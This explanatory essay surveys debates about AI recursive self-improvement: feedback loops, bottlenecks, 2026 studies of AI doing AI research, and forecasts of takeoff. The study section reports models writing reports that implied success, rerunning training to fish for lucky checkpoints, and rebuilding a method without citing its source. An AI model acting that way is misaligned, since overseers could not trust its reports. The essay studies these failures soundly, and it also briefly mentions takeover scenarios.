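Marvin Minsky, who had talked with Ray Solomonoff about self-improving machines at Dartmouth, wrote in 1966 that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once people had devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". He did not say what would make the capacity genuine. Samuel's checkers program had improved itself seven years earlier, but then levelled off.

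J. Storrs Hall objected in 2008 that recursive self-improvement was a kind of Catch-22, because a machine would need abilities well beyond a human's to start it. Many people with human-level intelligence were already working on AI and progress had not exploded, so one more researcher of the same quality would not change that. The objection is weaker if people can copy the machine thousands of times, since thousands of extra researchers might matter even if none is unusually good.

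Recent writers tend to replace the single threshold with a series of steps. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, starts by observing that if people vanished from any major industry today, its output would fall by 100%; a combine harvester, for example, does nothing without a farmer. She defines "adequacy" as the point at which machines could just barely keep an industry going by themselves. Full automation of AI research is a much later milestone, at which the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%.

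*The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the steps of self-improvement as overlapping S-shaped curves. Each curve represents one kind of work that helps build the next AI. Weak systems can do some kinds, such as simple coding, but others require stronger systems. Progress is fast while systems climb the steep part of a curve, and slow if they finish one curve before they can start the next.

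*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, by the research group Epoch AI, offers a way to track the automation of AI research and development. It divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each, from 0 to 5. Anthropic has published a cruder measure of its own. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that by Anthropic's count, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

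Even a smooth rise in automation can produce a sudden rise in speed because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply to the question in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. This can happen, for example, if AI does a growing share of the work 100 times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their usual speed.

| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speed |
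|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as fast |
| 90% | 9 times as fast |
| 99% | 50 times as fast |
| 100% | 100 times as fast |

Automating the first half of a laboratory's work doubles its pace, while going from 98 to 99 percent automation raises the pace from 50 to 100 times the original. A laboratory that automated its work at a steady rate could therefore see modest gains for years, then enormous ones within months. That would explain a transition as short as the one Good expected, without requiring any one ability to appear suddenly.

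Kapoor and Narayanan draw the opposite lesson from the same rule. As long as some slow part of the work can't be automated, speeding up everything else a hundredfold achieves little. They add that a bottleneck may not be visible until the others have been removed. Hardly anyone realised that AI companies would need to build power supplies for their data centres until the companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the buildings. The table doesn't show which lesson is right, because that depends on what is in the last 10%.

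### Software, chips and factories

The world's first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, shows why the speed of a feedback loop depends on its slowest step. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction could not sustain itself without the about 0.6% of neutrons that were released late, as fission products broke down. Yudkowsky notes that if the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

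He expected the same of machines. An AI that can rewrite its own software can use the improvement at once, but if it needs better chips, it has to wait for somebody to build them.

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the Oxford research group Forethought distinguished three such loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the fastest, AI improves its own software and runs it on existing chips. In the second, AI also designs better chips that existing factories can make. In the third, which is Zuse and Moore's production loop with computers as the product, AI and robots take over the whole chip industry, including the factories and the machines inside them.

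The argument in 2026 is mostly about whether the software loop can run by itself. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the loop in a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In the scenario he described, a laboratory has fixed computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI systems would use that computing power much more efficiently to do AI research, which would produce still better systems, and the loop would continue "for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out". The laboratory might then make ten years' progress in six months. Erdil considers this possible but thinks the evidence for it is weak.

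The main objection is that AI research consists largely of experiments, which use chips. A laboratory that could run 100 experiments a week, one in 20 of which led to an improvement, would find five improvements a week. An AI that thought of a million more ideas would add nothing to that, because the laboratory couldn't test them. An AI that chose better experiments would help, but even perfect choices couldn't yield more than 100 improvements a week. After that, progress would depend on making the experiments smaller or getting more chips.

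That still leaves room for a twentyfold gain, but these numbers are invented, and the actual gain depends on the real ones. If good researchers already choose well, there is little to gain. If experiments on small models predict the results of large ones, the laboratory can run many more than 100. Ashby would have recognised the problem, since both remedies get more selection from each test.

Faster coding faces a similar limit. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled what happens when AI speeds up programming but not the rest of a researcher's job. In the strictest case, where neither kind of work can replace the other, someone who spent half the week on other things can at most double their output, even if coding takes no time. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and in practice researchers can change how they work, for example by writing code for experiments that would once have been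 too much trouble.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI think the data behind the dispute are weaker than most people realise. One problem is that AI companies' staff and computing power have grown together, so past progress provides little evidence of what would happen if research effort multiplied while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They would rather see experiments than more arguments about old data. A company could test this by giving some research teams far less computing power than others and comparing their results, though this would slow down some of its own research.

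Data might be another bottleneck, if improving it required knowledge that AI researchers lack. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paid for a study that compared collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he reports that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. This is ordinary machine-learning work, so an AI that could do it might also improve its own data. The finding covers only public collections and the first stage of training. For later stages, companies also pay doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce material.

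If the software loop stalls, the slower loops remain. Hanson's machine-run economy would double at least roughly as fast as Moore hoped his artificial plants would. A production loop at that pace would take longer to start than a software loop, because somebody has to build the first factories, but it would not run out of chips.

Yudkowsky imagined a way for an AI to bypass the factories. An AI that had worked out how proteins fold could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours. It could use the proteins to build molecular machines, and use those to make much faster processors. This is similar to Zuse's germ cell, but it starts from biology instead of a lathe. Within ten years of Yudkowsky's paper, AI had largely solved protein structure prediction, but no one has built the molecular factories, which require much more than predicting a protein's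 shape.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests judging takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make each calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work. She suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI expect it to match human thinking soon but to change the physical world slowly.

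### Can machines do the research yet?

Machines can improve themselves when a computer can score the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, is a program that writes code, including its own. It keeps an archive of its versions and selects among them by how well they do on programming tests. Parts of the procedure that runs the search never change, which was also true of Samuel's checkers program. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks.

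The improvements such systems find are often small. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, another LessWrong essay, quotes the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who let AI agents adjust the training of a small language model. The changes that worked included new values for a few constants and even a different random seed. Karpathy called the adjustments real but not yet ground-breaking research. Small gains can add up, but finding the easy ones gives little indication of how many harder ones remain.

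Two 2026 studies gave AI something closer to a whole research project. The first, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had finished training too early for their training data to include the method. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

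Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but Sol's method slowed training, and at equal running times the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and took advantage of lucky results. Fable 5's notes describe the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs of a useless method will beat the average by nearly two points. A company that used such a model would have to check all its work, which would use up some of the time the model saved.

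The human method was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several bad results. Part of the models' difficulty was therefore in carrying out an idea rather than having one. But this was a single task, and its method may be unusually hard to reproduce.

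In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question, with a $3,000 budget for using the model, further credits for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agent had written.

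The agent did all the engineering without help, but both reviewers rejected its papers. They gave one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The best mark was for originality, where one paper scored 3 out of 4. The agent had proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but it dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after trying them on small or artificial datasets. It spent less than half its budget and stopped hours early. It also had other AI systems review its drafts dozens of times, and they never recommended acceptance. The agent usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach.

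The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accepted this risk because anonymous review is also unreliable. When the same conference sent papers to two separate committees, about half of the papers accepted by one would have been rejected by the other. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If ten papers each have an independent 20% chance of acceptance, there is an 89% chance that at least one will get in.

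The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two projects are still a very small sample. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for doubting explosive progress, so they recruited colleagues who did not share those doubts.

Later tests with other designs support the same conclusion. In November, five models fell short of the target in FrontierML, a set of 25 research challenges in which each agent has 12 hours and must design its own experiments and measures of success (Radar Digital, *FrontierML*, 2026). The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Models kept getting better at long tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff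 found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

These failures are compatible with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. People there still decide what to try and whether it has worked, while agents do much of the work in between. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who relied most on AI increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the beginning of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August.

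### How much of the research can a machine check?

Patel thinks the missing judgement may matter less than it seems. By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved famous mathematical problems without showing much ability to ask deep new questions, a weakness the philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out. This weakness is serious for mathematicians, who want understanding, but AI companies mainly want methods that work, and they can test those. A model's error in predicting text it has not seen is an exact measure of progress in the first stage of training, and Patel suggests other measures, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game.

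His historical example is the transformer, the design behind current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Patel reports that, according to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, people could have invented it two years earlier because the main ideas were already known. A machine that never tires and has read everything should be good at finding useful combinations of existing ideas. But the right ideas are much easier to pick out in hindsight than they were in 2015, when they were among thousands of others that led nowhere.

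Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that he had skipped the hard part, defining a measure that a machine can't satisfy by cheating. Fable 5's search for lucky checkpoints is the kind of cheating she meant. Patel answered that real advances show up on many measures at once. The transformer was built for translation but also turned out to be good at generating images, whereas a trick that exploits one test is unlikely to help with others. This is a good reason to use many tests, though people still have to choose them and notice when they stop measuring anything useful.

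Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to make rapid progress wherever a computer can score the result, such as in making existing systems cheaper to run, but they do not think this will lead to recursive self-improvement in all areas. Patel expects a system that is narrowly good at AI research to produce successors that are better at nearly everything, as GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at almost any task. Both sides could check their predictions by watching whether models that AI improved by optimizing for scores also get better at work that was not scored.

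### The odds in November 2026

In the debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, after which weaknesses such as needing too much data would "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

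Both men thought either figure, 20% or 50%, was high enough for governments to need a plan. They differed mostly in how confident they were that the software loop could run on a fixed supply of chips. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). Patel had expected to wait most of a decade until that autumn, when he changed his estimate to 2030 at the latest.

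Forecasters who know the field well have recently underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. These errors are a reason to take forecasts of short timelines more seriously, but they mainly concern how much AI helps while people still direct the work. Nobody has yet observed how the pace of progress changes after people stop directing it.

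For 2027, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence, while Erdil predicted AI that could beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
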